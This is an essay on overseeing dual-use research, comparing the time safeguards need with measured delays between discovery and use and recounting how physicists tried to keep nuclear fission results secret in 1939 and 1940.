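# Dual-use oversight when discoveries reach use almost at once

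## Dual-use oversight and the time it needs

Dual-use research produces results that people can apply directly both to benefit and to serious harm. Nuclear physics, cryptography, microbiology and software security have all produced such research, and in each field governments, funders, journals and the scientists themselves have tried to keep the benefit while preventing the harm. Nearly everything they have tried takes time, because people have to see the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. Years often passed between a discovery and its first working use, and overseers did much of their work in that interval. If AI shortens it, only some of their methods will keep working.

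Researchers at an American pharmaceutical company had spent years building AI models that predict how toxic a molecule is. For a talk at a security conference, they set the software to search for more toxic molecules instead of less toxic ones. As Evans (2022) recounts in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, it produced 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six hours. Among them were the nerve agent VX and many new compounds that the software rated as more potent than known chemical weapons.

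To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, somebody would still have to make one of the compounds, keep it stable and deliver it. This work is an example of translation, which is everything that turns a discovery into something usable, from design through testing and production to adoption. Translation usually takes up most of the gap, the time between a discovery and its first working use. A discovery's gap to a beneficial use can be shorter or longer than its gap to a harmful one.

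Definitions of dual-use research vary in breadth. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) includes any peaceful research that someone could deliberately misuse to endanger health or the environment. It reserves "dual-use research of concern" for work that someone could easily use to cause harm with little or no modification. Evans instead argues that all research is dual use, because new threats tend to come from fields that nobody is watching. That is a fair point about unexpected threats, but an overseer who treats all research alike cannot decide what to look at first. The word "directly" in the definition keeps the category small enough to oversee.

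### Where each safeguard acts

A dangerous result passes through several steps before it hurts anyone. People propose, fund and carry out the research, news of the result spreads, others turn it into a working technology, and someone uses it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the later part of this path for AI systems into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact, and sorts interventions by the step each one comes just before. Interventions for older technologies can be sorted the same way.

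Security review can act earliest, since it examines research for possible harm before anyone funds, conducts or publishes it. At the funding stage, the White House released a US policy on high-risk life-science research on July 28, 2026. According to the National Institutes of Health notice *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger traits, such as spreading more easily. It also introduces independent assessments for some other projects. Many journals check manuscripts for dual-use risk just before publication, but they do so voluntarily and unevenly, and the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that no international standard exists for weighing the risks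 against the benefits.

Secrecy can delay the spread of a discovery, but only until somebody else makes the same one. The discoverers may agree to keep quiet, or a government may order them to. In the United States, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention to anyone but federal agents. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a case from the 1970s in which the threatened penalty was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

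A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research, and it applies to experiments not yet done. Its main use is to give people time to assess the risk and make more lasting arrangements. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, finds research easier to halt than a technology already on the market, because much of it depends on public money and the researchers form small, close networks.

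Control of materials acts during translation. A state or supplier withholds something the builder cannot do without, such as enriched uranium or made-to-order DNA, and this can work long after the knowledge is public. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, has a similar effect without anyone arranging it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a foreign power that buys stolen weapons documents may still need the people who know how to use them, so governments could try to keep those people from going to work for it.

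Technical standards take effect somewhat later in translation, when makers and users agree on a common specification, such as an encryption method. Products that follow a safe standard keep its protection wherever they are used. But a standard is hard to replace once everyone follows it, which is a drawback if someone later finds a weakness in it.

Norms and treaties mostly influence the decision to use a weapon. A norm is a shared expectation about what nobody may do, whether or not a law states it. Some agreements apply earlier, to developing or possessing a weapon. For example, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is meant to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

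Repair and defence come last. They leave the dangerous knowledge in place and are meant to reduce the damage from its use, for example through a patch for a software flaw or a vaccine. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, from remedy, which limits the damage after it has succeeded. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails and so gets into an arms manufacturer's files. Defence would be training staff to recognise such emails, and remedy would be planting misleading documents among the real ones so that the buyer of the stolen files cannot trust them.

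### The timing condition

A safeguard that responds to a discovery works only if the time to notice the danger, plus the time to decide what to do, plus the time to put the decision in place, is shorter than the gap to harmful use. With *n*, *d* and *p* for the three steps and *g* for the gap, all counted from the discovery:

*n* + *d* + *p* < *g*

In a hypothetical case, six months pass after a laboratory's discovery before anybody in a position to act sees that it could do serious harm. A committee then needs a year to settle on a control, and writing the rules, hiring inspectors and getting suppliers to comply takes another eighteen months. The control is therefore in place thirty-six months after the discovery. If the first harmful use would come after five years, that leaves two years to spare. If it would come after two years, the control is a year late, and halving the committee's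 time would still leave it six months late. If it would come after three months, the harm occurs before anybody in a position to act has noticed the danger, so a faster committee could not prevent that first use.

Arriving on time is only a minimum condition, because a control can still be the wrong one or be ignored. A late control can still be useful, since it may prevent a second attack. The steps can also overlap, for instance when officials draft rules while the committee is still sitting, in which case adding up the time for each step overstates the delay.

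Bernardi and colleagues describe much the same sequence in society's adjustment to AI, as a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and implementing them. (AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the related term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an AI capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.) Any step in the cycle can be the slow one. In the drug-discovery case, the researchers were slow to notice the risk. Evans reports that they had worked with neurotoxins and with Ebola but had not thought of misuse until they were invited to the conference. With smoking, the later steps were slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the harm was widely understood for decades before society put measures in place to reduce it.

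### Reactive and standing safeguards

The condition applies to reactive safeguards, which people start to build only after a discovery alarms them. With a standing safeguard, people have done most of the deciding and building before the discovery, perhaps with another danger in mind, and they then have to recognise the new case and apply the rule. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, wrote such a rule into a cryptography grant. Under the terms Wallerstein quotes, the researcher had to report any result that might need classification and hold back publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. This could still delay publication, but everyone knew the limit beforehand, and nobody had to invent a procedure after the result came in.

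Engineers cannot calculate every path to disaster in systems as complex as nuclear power stations and airliners. Parson attributes the safety record of these systems to several layers of protection, built into equipment, operating procedures and training so that one failure does not set off the next. These standing safeguards do not require anyone to foresee the particular accident.

The weak point of standing safeguards is that somebody has to guess what kind of thing to guard against. Evans criticises American biosecurity rules because officials wrote them around known pathogens and known groups of concern, and so gave the least attention to the areas where new threats were most likely to appear. The 2026 policy partly addresses this criticism. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), it replaces the limited list of pathogens used in earlier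 frameworks with an assessment of the research's possible consequences. Reviewers should catch more unexpected threats this way, but they must also make judgements where they could once consult a list, and that probably brings back some of the deciding time that a standing rule saves.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave what has become the standard account of why control so often comes late. While a technology is young, people could still change its course, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The early lack of knowledge lengthens the time it takes to notice a harm, and the later difficulty of control lengthens the time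 it takes to decide what to do and put the decision in place.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) set out and question the assumptions about time, knowledge and power on which the dilemma rests. Parson tests the dilemma against some forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks and finds it real but far from absolute. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, the exhaust from a new kind of engine may have familiar chemistry, and regulators can regulate the exhaust. Parson treats the most extreme risks from research separately. Knowledge of these risks is at its weakest because nobody has done the experiment before, but control is at its strongest because funders can refuse to pay for it. None of the catastrophes that some experts feared from early genetic engineering or particle colliders happened, which Parson acknowledges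 may have been due to good management or luck.

Dual-use research also differs from the cases Collingridge studied, which were largely about side effects. Smog had to appear over Los Angeles before anyone could trace it to cars. Deliberate misuse is easier to foresee because it can be enough to ask what an enemy would do with the result, but somebody has to ask. Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling report that he advised keeping several technical options open and preferring those where people can discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply.

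Lawyers describe a similar "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The US Office of Technology Assessment raised it in 1986, and the World Health Organization raised it for the life sciences in 2022 and again in 2026. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, finds two sides to the problem, and they match the two kinds of safeguard.

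Legislators write rules for current conditions, so standing safeguards become outdated. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. Soon afterwards, evidence began to suggest that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not change the rule until 1996. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower, which delays any response made after a problem appears. In the Microsoft antitrust case of 2001, the appeals court was judging six-year-old conduct involving software that was already obsolete.

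Marchant saw two ways to solve the pacing problem, slowing science down or speeding the law up, and thought the first highly unlikely for any technology with great economic or military value. The evidence for the problem is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Marchant describes the court and food-additive cases as anecdotal and notes that scholars still dispute how far rule-making has slowed, and why. Most of the figures on the technology side are growing totals of transistors on a chip, DNA sequences in a database, or patents. These totals show that there is more to oversee, but not how long a discovery takes to reach use. The timing condition depends on that delay, which researchers have to measure separately.

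Even where the gap is long, oversight may fail, because waiting can entrench a technology. While regulators hold off, it gathers users, suppliers and investors who will resist any change. Andrew Askland, in the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), describes technologies as "locked in" once so many other systems depend on them that they are difficult or impossible to change. In the timing condition, this means that *d* and *p* can grow while the overseers wait. Suppose that the gap in the invented example is ten years instead of five, and that a profitable industry grows up around the discovery in the first five years. Overseers who could have decided and acted in two and a half years at the beginning may now need six. If they start at the end of year five, they will then finish in year eleven, a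 year too late.

This objection is strongest where beneficial use comes well before harmful use, because an invention still in the laboratory has few supporters. Even an entrenched technology can sometimes still be controlled. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and Parson finds that advocates of pollution control often lost the first dispute or two. As pollution grew and cleaner methods proved workable, the case for controls became easier to win, and the controls largely caught up.

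## How long discoveries have taken to reach use

The timing condition depends on *g*, the gap to harmful use. Economists and medical researchers have measured gaps since at least the 1960s, but only for beneficial uses, namely products, treatments and public health policies. Their averages range from under four years to more than a century, partly because technologies differ greatly and partly because researchers measure between different events. An average therefore means little unless its start and end points are given.

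### Industry

*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, contains an early set of measurements of the time from discovery to use. Congress had set up the commission in 1964, when many Americans feared that automation was causing unemployment. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for the commission and divided the time each took into two periods. The first, incubation, ran from the basic discovery and the proof that it was technically feasible until a developer saw a market and committed money. The second, commercial development, lasted until the product or process went on sale. Lynn's averages, in years, were as follows.

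| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The average gap between discovery and use shrank by 23 years. Shorter incubation, the period before anyone committed money to making a product of the discovery, accounted for 21 of those years, while development sped up only a little. Federally funded innovations incubated for 12 years and privately funded ones for 24, but both took seven years to develop. A strong motive and ready money seem to shorten incubation much more than development.

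The commission warned that twenty cases were too few to be conclusive. The last group must be especially small, because commercial development of every innovation in the sample had started by 1950. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 12 other innovations in four industries for the same commission. He found that they took an average of about 14 years to go from invention to commercial introduction, and then another one to 15 years before half the firms in the industry had adopted them.

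A later study, Mansfield's *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), measured the time from an academic finding to its first commercial use. Research executives at 76 large American firms identified which of their new products and processes from 1975 to 1985 would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. For these, the average lag was seven years overall, 4.2 years for instruments, 8.8 for drugs and 9.8 for metals. Bigger firms were slower, by about four and a half months for every extra billion dollars of annual sales.

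Two of Mansfield's choices lower the average. If an innovation drew on several findings, he counted from the latest one. He also left out research more than 15 years old, so no gap in his data could be longer than that.

A patent application usually comes before a sale, so studies that measure only the time to an application can find a shorter gap. The European Research Council, a public funder of basic research, looked at 6,671 projects that it had funded between 2007 and 2016. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) gives the average time between a paper and a patent application that cites it. That average covers only the 40% of projects that had produced such a citation. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, describes a study that also counted papers linked to a patent through other patents. Of the papers that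 had been cited at least once, 80% connected to a later patent, and the payoff took "a couple of decades". Both results describe how science reaches patents, and the second figure is about five times the first.

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long 46 major new products were on the American market before competitors began to sell their own versions. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. This interval comes after the gap between discovery and first use, but it affects how hard control will be, because a regulator's job is much easier while there is only one maker.

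Technologies take even longer to spread across countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Their averages for individual technologies range from 119 years for steam and motor ships to two years for 4G mobile networks.

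Nobody recorded most of these arrivals, so Fink and colleagues inferred each one by fitting a curve to the growth of a technology's use in a country and working back from the curve's shape to a starting date. Only 57% of the estimates were plausible and precise enough to keep. The result is also an average over countries, and the leading ones were often using a technology decades before the rest. These figures are therefore far too long for somebody trying to prevent a first attack, who needs to know about the earliest user.

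### Medicine

People who write about medical research often say that it takes 17 years to reach practice. Three estimates came to 17 years, but they measured different things. The first was a sum of published durations for successive stages, from original research to use by doctors. The second came from tracing papers on the care of newborns back through four generations of citations, which gave between 13 and 21 years depending on the treatment. In the third, 17 years was the upper limit for bringing a drug from discovery to market.

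Their agreement may be a coincidence, or it may arise partly because longer gaps are hard to follow through citation records, which would limit how long a gap any such estimate could show. By 2011 researchers had published at least 23 papers with figures for medical time lags, but few of them were comparable. Some covered the time from ethical approval to publication, others covered the time from publication to a clinical guideline, and only one followed the research all the way into practice.

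A better-defined figure comes from a 2008 study in *Science* by researchers in the United States and Greece. They took treatments that very highly cited papers had reported to be effective and traced each back to its first description. Hopkin's *Drugs Move Slowly through Development Pipeline* gives the typical interval between the two as about 24 years. The middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. One HIV drug went from patent through clinical trials in only four years. The researchers thought this might be because its team included both laboratory scientists and clinicians.

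These totals don't show how long each stage took. Hanney and colleagues calculated that for interventions in heart disease and mental health in *How long does biomedical research take?* They measured from when an intervention had been defined and chosen for testing to the start of its national roll-out in the United Kingdom. Each stage ends when the next one starts, even if the earlier work is still going on. Phase I trials are the first tests in people, phase II trials look for signs that a treatment works, and phase III trials compare it with the alternatives on a large scale. Figures are in years, and some rest on estimated dates.

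| Case | Discovery to first human research | Phase I to phase II | Phase II to phase III | Phase III or human research to first review | Review to first policy statement | Policy statement to implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine (heart disease drug) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine (psychiatric drug) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm | 0 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
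| Passive smoking, to widespread bans | 14 | – | – | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
| Smoking and ill health, to ban on television advertising | 12 | – | – | 6 | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| Smoking and ill health, to wider advertising ban | 12 | – | – | 6 | 30 | 6 | 54 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | – | – | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | – | – | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
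| Early intervention for schizophrenia | 6 | – | – | reviews came after implementation | 7 | 5 | 18 |

Amlodipine moved quickly at first. Its first trial in people began three years after discovery, phase II followed one year later, and phase III two years after that. Ten years then passed before the first review of the research, and another seven before the first policy statement, which took effect within the year. The company had strong commercial reasons to speed up the trials, but it had less influence over when reviewers and officials acted.

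Some of the delay was useful. Aneurysm screening looks for a dangerous swelling in the body's main artery so that surgeons can repair it before it bursts. But some swellings would never have burst, and the operation carries serious risks, so only a large, slow trial could establish whether screening would do more good than harm. In other cases, too few people had the tacit knowledge that a beneficial use required. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, took eight to ten years to reach use after the first policy statement, partly because the National Health Service had too few trained therapists.

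### Whether gaps were shrinking before AI

Several industrial measurements suggest that the lag between discovery and use was shortening. Lynn's total lag fell from 37 years to 14, and the interval before competition began, as measured by Agarwal and Gort, fell by nine-tenths. Mansfield repeated his survey with 77 firms for the years 1986 to 1994 and found a significantly shorter lag than before, according to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, a summary of the follow-up paper. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags had fallen over two centuries, most of all in poorer countries. But those countries fell further behind in how intensively they used each technology once they had it.

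The evidence for the recent part of this trend is weaker than it looks. Fink and colleagues put the average adoption lag at 50 years before 1950 and 15 years after 2000. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, which include only two technologies from after 2000, 3G with a lag of seven years and 4G with two. Every technology in their data from after 1990 is a generation of mobile network, and a new generation can use many of the masts and customers of the last one. The data also cannot include long lags for 4G, because it first went into service in 2009 and the records stop in 2023, which limits any observed lag to 14 years. The average leaves out countries that had not adopted 4G by then, and it will rise as they do.

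In other cases the gap stayed about the same or grew. Mansfield's figure of seven years for 1975 to 1985 is almost the same as the 7.2 years Gellman had found for 1953 to 1973, although Gellman covered more industries and had no 15-year cut-off. The time medicines spend between phase I and phase III trials has changed little over the decades. In clean energy, *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* reports that the average time from a scientific publication to a patent using its findings rose from about five years to about eight after the 1980s. Fink and colleagues estimate an average adoption lag of 56 years for solar power, counted from the silicon cell Bell Labs made in 1954.

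The figures suggest that, before AI, people had become quicker to notice a discovery's uses, copy one another and extend existing networks. There is little evidence that they had become much quicker at the development and testing in between.

### Biases in the averages

All these studies include only discoveries that have already been put to use. They leave out discoveries that will never be used and those that will be used later. If researchers could include the later ones, the average gap between discovery and use would rise. It would probably rise most for recent decades, because a recent discovery can appear in the data only if it was put to use quickly. This alone may explain part of the apparent acceleration.

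The date of "discovery" is also a choice, and it can affect the measured lag more than anything that happened afterwards. The electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, took 306 years counting from the earliest publication behind it. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and get an average lag of 37 years, but people were driving electric cars before 1900. Neither choice is wrong, since modern electric cars owe little to the early ones. For oversight, the most useful starting point is when an informed person could first have seen the danger, but people writing histories of successful products have no reason to record it.

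Wartime projects can move unusually fast. Nuclear fission went from the laboratory to a bomb in less than seven years. Economists studying ordinary innovation have good reason to set such cases aside, but they deserve extra weight when assessing misuse, because the people most likely to turn a discovery into a weapon often have an urgent motive and a government's money. They can skip most of what Lynn called incubation. If his figures for commercial development are any guide, that leaves five to eight years of work, a period that barely changed while the total, including incubation, fell from 37 years to 14.

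### The gap to harmful use

Someone who means to do harm can also skip most of the medical timetable, because they don't have to prove that a substance is safe or get a health service to approve it. In Hanney and colleagues' two drug cases, the work before the first human trial took three of amlodipine's 23 years and four of olanzapine's 20. The remaining years went on trials, reviews of the research and policy decisions, in which doctors and officials make sure that a treatment is safe, works and is worth the money.

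The end points for beneficial and harmful uses also differ. Hanney and colleagues measured the time to a national roll-out, but doctors could prescribe amlodipine well before that, so even the gap to its first beneficial use was shorter than 23 years. A harmful use may need to happen only once, in one place, and it does not have to work reliably.

The gap between discovery and harmful use can therefore be far shorter than the published averages. Suppose again that a control takes three years to put in place, counted from the discovery. It would be ready twenty years early if the gap were 23 years, but it would have no margin if the gap were three years, the time amlodipine took to reach its first human trial. The discovery and the speed of the overseers are the same in both cases, and only the end point used to measure the gap differs.

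Those three years are not an estimate of how long misuse would take. They include safety tests in animals, which an attacker could skip, but leave out the work of turning a compound into a weapon. An attacker usually has to do that work in secret, often with less money than a drug company and without its experienced chemists. So harmful use can also take longer than beneficial use, or never happen. This is most likely when production is difficult, as it would be for many of the molecules the drug-discovery software listed. It is least likely when the discovery is already close to a finished tool, as a newly found software flaw can be.

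An average is a poor planning figure because overseers have to act in time for each discovery. The study that found a typical gap of 24 years for famous treatments also included an HIV drug that took four. Overseers who planned for the typical gap would have been decades too slow if something as fast as the HIV drug had been dangerous. They need to know how short the shortest gaps are, but most of the published work concentrates on typical ones.

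The delay before a discovery helps patients and the delay before it can be used for harm respond to different changes. If regulators speed up trials and officials write guidelines sooner, only the first gets shorter. Faster design or cheaper production can shorten both, so it matters which stages AI speeds up. Medical funders have good reason to want every stage to go faster. One estimate of the health gains from British research on heart disease put the return at 13% a year if results reach patients after ten years, and at 6% if they take twenty-five.

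Defenders are at a disadvantage when their defence is a medicine, because a vaccine or an antidote has to go through the trials that the attacker skipped. The safety testing that lengthens the beneficial gap therefore also lengthens *p*, the time needed to put a protective measure in place. A new antidote that moved at olanzapine's pace would not enter phase III trials until eleven years after its discovery. Regulators can go faster when they judge the need great enough. In the United States they let companies apply for approval of almost all AIDS drugs without finishing large trials, and HIV drugs had the shortest development times of any group. But the patients for those drugs were already dying, whereas a defence against an attack that has not happened yet would mostly go to healthy people, for whom skipping a safety trial is much harder to justify.

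## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1946: secrecy agreed among scientists

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb 79 months later, in July 1945. Unlike a new drug, a bomb needs no clinical trials before it is used, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with one three weeks after the test. Between the discovery and the test, a small group of physicists tried to keep their results from Germany. They failed in 1939 but succeeded in 1940 through a voluntary scheme. Historians still disagree about how much difference the scheme made.

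### A secret patent

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy with existing knowledge was "talking moonshine". The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin soon after Hitler came to power. While walking through London, he thought of a way it might be done. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, these could strike two more nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself.

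Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, describe how Szilard filed patents from the spring of 1934 to control the idea rather than profit from it. He assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to prevent its publication. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the participants' papers and interviews, he proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's senior physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the elements he had in mind, and they suspected him of wanting money.

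By 21 December 1938 Szilard had given up too, and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He did not know that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had just found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. On 26 January 1939 he cabled London to cancel his letter. The patent had been in place years before the discovery, but it could keep only Szilard's own idea secret and did not bind chemists in Berlin.

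### Which results mattered

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases a great deal of energy and a few neutrons. Suppose that each fission releases *ν* neutrons and that a fraction *f* of them go on to split another nucleus. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is then

*k* = *ν* × *f*

A chain reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is below 1. It holds steady at 1 and grows above 1. In 1939 physicists at Columbia University in New York estimated that each fission releases about 2 neutrons (*ν*), so half of them would have to cause another fission to sustain the reaction. A team in Paris estimated about 3.5, so 29% would be enough. The true figure is about 2.5, which requires 40%.

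The fraction *f* depends on the materials. Some neutrons escape through the surface, and impurities absorb others. In natural uranium, slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of the metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb faster neutrons without splitting. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, works well but was very scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap but had to be extremely pure.

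Engineers can get the material for a bomb either by separating out uranium-235 or by building a reactor, in which some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, another explosive element. Neither route was clear in early 1939. Most physicists who thought about a bomb at all pictured one made of tons of natural uranium, which they correctly judged impractical.

### The attempt of 1939

Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to find out whether fission released neutrons and, if it did, to keep the news from Germany. Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy who had just joined Columbia, was the nearest person who might make the same discovery. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that he sent Fermi a message through their colleague Isidor Rabi, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent and called that remote.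 Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if you may die of it. Both Fermi and Szilard thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, warning that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and saying he would cable if the physicists in New York agreed to hold anything back. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission work, but not secrecy. No cable came. The French concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

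Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the same neutrons on 3 March, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend. Fermi's group confirmed the result by another method. On 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to delay publication, and he agreed to go along with the majority. When they heard about the French paper, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended, was still unpublished. They left the decision to George Pegram, the department head.

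While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends quickly recruited allies. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew one of Joliot's colleagues well, cabled a proposal to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington that had also observed neutrons. Szilard's friends also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr, the most respected figure in the field, joined too, although he did not expect fission to produce a devastating explosion and thought it would be close to impossible to keep important results from military experts.

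The French refused, and by 7 April the exchange of cables was over. Joliot's team later gave Weart and others several reasons:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were behind the plan, and they could not believe that every laboratory would keep to it.
- If somebody else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb.
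- Manuscripts passing between four countries would probably leak to Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood why chain reactions mattered.

The French also mistakenly thought the secret was out, because an American news agency had reported on 24 February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Those neutrons appeared seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable but did not persuade them.

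Pegram then let the Columbia papers appear, and by Szilard's account his decision also rested on a mistake. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew about the Columbia results, and took this as proof that word had spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. The estimate was too high, so it made a chain reaction look easier than it was. On 24 April two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. The British government began asking about Belgian uranium on 26 April. Three days later, at a conference on uranium in Berlin, officials decided to secure all the stocks in Germany.

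Badash and colleagues think nobody could have suppressed fission itself, because scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. The neutron count was harder to obtain. Only Paris and New York were then running that kind of experiment, so an agreement between the two teams to stay silent could have delayed the news, though probably only by months. German physicists already knew about fission, and in June one of them, Siegfried Flügge, published a review explaining that a large enough mass of uranium would explode in under a ten-thousandth of a second.

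### The Reference Committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in America continued. The government had set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, but it showed no interest in censorship, and in April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

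Some physicists were already withholding their work. In February Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation showing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He saw that this was a lot to ask of people who had not yet made their names, and suggested a fund to compensate them. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

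Because secrecy depended on personal favours, some sensitive work was bound to be published. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reporting the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had a better arrangement under way. That spring he had proposed that the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, control publication in American journals. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the physicist Henry Smyth wrote in 1945, describes how the resulting Reference Committee worked. When editors doubted whether a paper on uranium was safe to print, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated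 it to a subcommittee of six. Breit then told the editor what the subcommittee had decided, though nobody had the power to make the editor comply. Harmless papers went ahead. The committee sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit said he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals were cooperating within a year, and together they covered every field of defence-related research.

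Breit's plan worked where the 1939 plan had failed because he needed only Americans to agree. In 1939 a single laboratory in Paris could wreck the scheme, but by June 1940 France was falling and British physicists were already withholding their results. The offer to authors does not explain the difference, because Weisskopf's cable in 1939 had also promised to protect priority and circulate manuscripts. Breit also worked through journal editors, who were easier to reach than every physicist who might make a sensitive discovery. An editor could also catch a paper like the one by McMillan and Abelson, who did not know it was dangerous.

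Breit wrote as a member of a National Academy committee, whereas Szilard had been a foreigner without a job. Breit told Weart in *Gregory Breit* (1975) that some colleagues were sceptical at first, and that prejudice against Szilard kept him off the list of people Breit consulted. Opinion had also changed with the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

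### What the secrecy covered

Weart lists the main discoveries behind the bomb and divides them according to whether physicists published them at the time. The dates are his.

| Date | Discovery | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Particles can make ordinary elements radioactive | Yes |
| December 1938 | Neutrons split uranium | Yes |
| March 1939 | Fission releases neutrons | Yes |
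| March 1939 | Each fission releases two or three | Yes |
| March 1939 | Uranium-235 is the form that splits | Yes |
| June 1939 to February 1940 | A reactor will work if a suitable moderator exists | No |
| Spring 1940 | Carbon is a suitable moderator | No |
| Spring 1940 | A reactor can produce plutonium | No |
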